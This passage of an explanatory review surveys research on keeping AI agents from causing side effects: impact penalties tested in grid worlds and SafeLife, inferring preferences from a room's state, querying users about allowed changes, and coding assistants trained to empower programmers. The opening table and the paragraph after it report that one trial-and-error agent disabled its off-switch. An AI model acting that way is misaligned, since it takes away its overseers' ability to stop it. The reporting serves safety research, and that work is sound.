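| Pushing a crate into a corner | Does the damage | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | Does the damage | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Disabling the off-switch | Does the damage | Does the damage | Avoids it |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoids it | Does the damage | Avoids it |
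| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

The AUP agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Another AUP agent, which learned by trial and error and compared only single steps, disabled the off-switch.

Turner and colleagues expected the relative reachability agent to pass every test if it used one idle step as its baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The version they tested used doing nothing from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. They therefore did not conclude that attainable utility is better than reachability, although the table seems to favour it.

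Five random goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that resembled "don't trap the crate". Turner and colleagues took the result as evidence that attainable utilities rise and fall together.

A calculation suggests why so few random goals can be enough to protect the crate. Suppose an agent can reach 20 states before it traps the crate and only 4 of them afterwards, and that it can stay in any state it reaches. After the crate is trapped, a random goal's best state has a 20% chance of still being reachable. The chance that this holds for all of five random goals is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But random goals would protect a worthless stone just as well if moving it ruled out as many states.

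### One random goal in a larger world

These grid worlds have dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder set of tests. Wainwright and Eckersley, who wrote it, thought that reachability and attainable utility penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread a long way.

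*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The levels also contained green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The paper measured damage as the distance between the green cells' positions at the end of a run and the positions they would have had if the agent had left them alone.

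SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn a separate random reward for each. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each picture of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do at this goal and then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

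| Task | Damage, compared with an agent without a penalty | Reward, compared with an agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with no information about green cells therefore did less damage to them in all four tasks, and lost reward in only one. This is the best evidence that a value-neutral penalty can work outside a toy example. The size of the benefit is less certain. In a second set of runs on the first task, the default settings left just over half of the damage instead of 28%, and the results seemed to depend on which levels were generated. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents mainly on the levels used in training. When every run took place in a new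 level, AUP agents did more damage than before, though still less than agents without a penalty.

AUP compares less favourably with a simpler penalty. Turner and colleagues trained another agent to minimise roughly the number of cells that differed from the start, the kind of count that gave the scattered gravel such a high score. This agent damaged the green cells less than the AUP agent did on the two tasks where AUP prevented the least damage, and it also did well on the first task. It earned less reward than the AUP agent on all three. In the task with random yellow cells, it wandered and usually earned nothing. This may be due more to its baseline than to counting cells, since it was penalised for yellow cells it hadn't created.

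It is also unclear why a single auxiliary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve a wide range of goals, so the loss can be detected using almost any one of them. But agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did surprisingly badly, although this explanation implies that more goals should work at least as well, as they had in the small grid worlds. A goal based on a random combination of pixels, without the compression network, halved the damage in the task with yellow cells and made little difference in the others. The penalty may also have helped in a way unrelated to preserving abilities. On two tasks, the AUP agent earned more reward than the agent without a penalty, and Turner and colleagues wondered whether the penalty was guiding it towards better ways of doing the task.

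### What the designers supplied

None of these penalties mentions a person's values, but the designers relied on their own values in several choices, most obviously in what to count as damage. In SafeLife, the damage score covers only green cells, so an agent could rearrange yellow ones without affecting it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes the difficulty of defining a damage score that would apply in many settings. The small grid worlds avoid this problem because they contain almost nothing except the object the designers wanted to protect. A test of neutrality would need an environment with a vase, a storeroom and 1,000 stones, where the agent could not spare all three.

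The second choice was how to describe the state. A random goal can depend only on differences that the description includes. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal came from shrunken grayscale pictures of the game. This worked for green patterns, which are visible, but a goal made from pictures of a real room couldn't distinguish the three buckets of water in Armstrong's example.

Krakovna and colleagues used their own preferences more directly when they set the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what they wanted. A choice among eight values conveys at most 3 bits, so it couldn't have specified which objects the agent should protect. But this tuning could make a penalty look better than it would perform in a new environment without a hidden score for choosing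 $\beta$.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggested a safer procedure of starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. In their small worlds, the agent never finished its task when the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing for any auxiliary goal, so the penalty was $\lambda$ and the total reward was $1 - \lambda$. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, finishing earned a total reward of 0.33. In SafeLife, they tuned the settings on the first task and used them for the rest, which is a fairer test than tuning each task separately. Agents with much stronger penalties stopped moving.

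This procedure works only if an inactive agent is harmless, and in these experiments it nearly always was. Both the SafeLife damage score and the penalty compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee, because if it had done nothing, it would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but admit that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task.

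### Preferences visible in a room

Doing nothing is usually safe in a house because the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this observation to infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. For example, if a vase is still whole in a room that somebody has walked through for months, that person probably took care not to break it.

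Their robot observes a room in which a person called Alice has been acting for some time. It considers the ways she could have behaved if she had various preferences, and looks for the preferences that make the present state of the room most likely:

$$\theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights on features such as "number of broken vases", and the sum covers every course of events $\tau$ that ends in the state the robot sees. The robot then adds these preferences to the reward for its own task.

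Suppose Alice would have a 20% chance of breaking the vase on each trip across the room if she didn't care about it, and would never break it if she did. After 5 trips, the vase is about 3 times as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't. After 20 trips, it is about 87 times as likely. If she never had a reason to go near the vase, the robot learns nothing about whether she cares from finding it intact.

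Shah and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability and with a penalty for any deviation from the features of the starting state.

| Test | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the shortest route | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid a toy train that keeps moving | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pick apples, with no reward for doing so | Fails | Fails | Passes |
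| Put a battery in the train, with a reward for keeping it running | Passes if the penalty is weak | Passes if the penalty is weak | Passes |
| Put a battery in the train, with no such reward | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The apple test is hardly fair to an impact penalty, which can only hold an agent back. The batteries are a better test of neutrality, because only Alice's wishes distinguish using up a battery from breaking a vase. Both penalties treat using a battery as damage, since nobody replaces it and the loss is irreversible. But the robot infers from the running train and the battery Alice has already used that she wants the train to run, so it uses the second battery when the train needs it.

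The distant vase shows the opposite weakness. The robot knew where Alice had started, and none of her sensible routes passed the vase, so it gave the vase almost no weight and broke it. When Shah and colleagues made the robot unsure where she had started, it considered routes that did pass the vase and left it alone. They also mention a more serious gap of the same kind. The method wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because nobody arranged for it to be there. A value-neutral penalty would protect the oxygen, since nearly every goal a person could have depends on it.

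Krakovna and colleagues had expected Shah's method to interfere with changes that the robot didn't cause, because it relies on the starting state. In the train test, the agent with the deviation penalty smashed the train to keep it where it was, but Shah's robot inferred that Alice had no preference about the train's position and didn't interfere. This is only one small example, but it suggests that inferring preferences from a state is different from trying to preserve that state.

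The method also makes mistakes about what Alice likes. It gave carpets a small positive value because her routes usually crossed them, and it inferred that she disliked batteries because using one up looks much like wanting to get rid of it. The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes 100 steps when she has had time to pick only two apples, it infers that she doesn't care much for apples. This error affects its estimate of what it should do more than its estimate of what it should avoid.

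Shah and colleagues wrote the list of features by hand and gave the robot complete knowledge of how its world worked. The robot inferred how much broken vases mattered, but the researchers had already decided to include broken vases in the list. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the handwritten features with learned ones and reproduced skills in a physics simulator from a single observed state. This makes the approach more practical, but imitating a skill is a different problem from avoiding damage.

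### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot can also ask its user which side effects are acceptable. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot divides the features of a house into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user answers a question about them.

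Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, it has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the robot can shorten the trip by moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are never worth disturbing, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

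Zhang and colleagues then look for the best single question about a limited number of features. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question of the same size, and the robot chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the robot may ask about two features, and the carpet route is worth 10, moving the first box 8, moving the second 7, going round both boxes 5, and never reaching the switch 0.

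| Features it asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | It may open the door and move the first box, but not dirty the carpet | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Carpet and first box | It may open the door and move the first box, but not dirty the carpet | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Door and first box | It may dirty the carpet, but not open the door | 10 − 0 = 10 |

It should therefore ask about the carpet and the door. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh tried to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

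The household's robot could find out whether the vase matters by asking one question, which it could not do by averaging over goals. But the method needs a list of features that match things the user understands, and a user who overlooks something when answering will permit damage. The answers are also only yes or no, so if the family forbids dirtying the carpets, the robot will let the bread burn rather than cross one. An impact penalty would let the robot weigh a dirty carpet against burnt bread, and it could also use the penalty to decide which unknown features are important enough to ask about.

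### Assistants that leave decisions to people

Experiments on language models have so far used looser versions of neutral measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents but replaces random goals with overseers' scores, which can include direct judgements of harm.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to a measure without human values by training coding assistants to raise a programmer's empowerment without inferring what the programmer was trying to build. Coding assistants suggest the next piece of code as the programmer types. An assistant that suggests a long block may make a decision that belonged to the programmer, who then has to find and undo the part that is wrong.

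Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what is predictable and then stop. For each point in an existing program, a language model estimates how likely the following text is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the continuation, $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that the language model gives it, and $\eta$ is a threshold. If $\eta = 1$, the probability of the whole continuation must stay above 0.5. Suppose the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The running products are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.41, so the assistant learns to stop after two.

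Predictable actions give programmers little empowerment, because the mutual information between what they write next and how their programs turn out can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will write next. Someone typing a standard line of code has little influence over the result at that moment. Ellis and colleagues have the assistant type such lines so that the programmer reaches the next real decision sooner. They estimate the uncertainty about what the programmer will write from a single continuation, which they acknowledge is a rough approximation.

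The first test of the assistants used another language model, Gemma-3-27B, as the programmer on 554 competition problems. Empower raised the proportion of problems solved by an average of 192% over assistants trained to copy stretches of code regardless of how predictable the code was. Gemma had also written the programs that the assistants trained on, which may have made it easy to assist. But Empower also led to more solved problems than the baselines when a Llama model was the programmer.

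Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone, and 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without that training, limited to about 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
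| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower, which is good evidence that they liked an assistant that interrupted less. This preference is weaker evidence for the theory of empowerment, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other assistant. A comparison with an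 untrained assistant that made equally short suggestions would separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of brevity.

The study also measured help rather than damage, and all the problems came from programming competitions, where a bad suggestion harms nobody. Nobody gave the assistant a goal, but the language model's estimates of what is predictable come from what people have usually written, so they contain a good deal of information about what programmers tend to want. If someone's program departs from the usual pattern, the assistant will probably finish their lines confidently and get them wrong.
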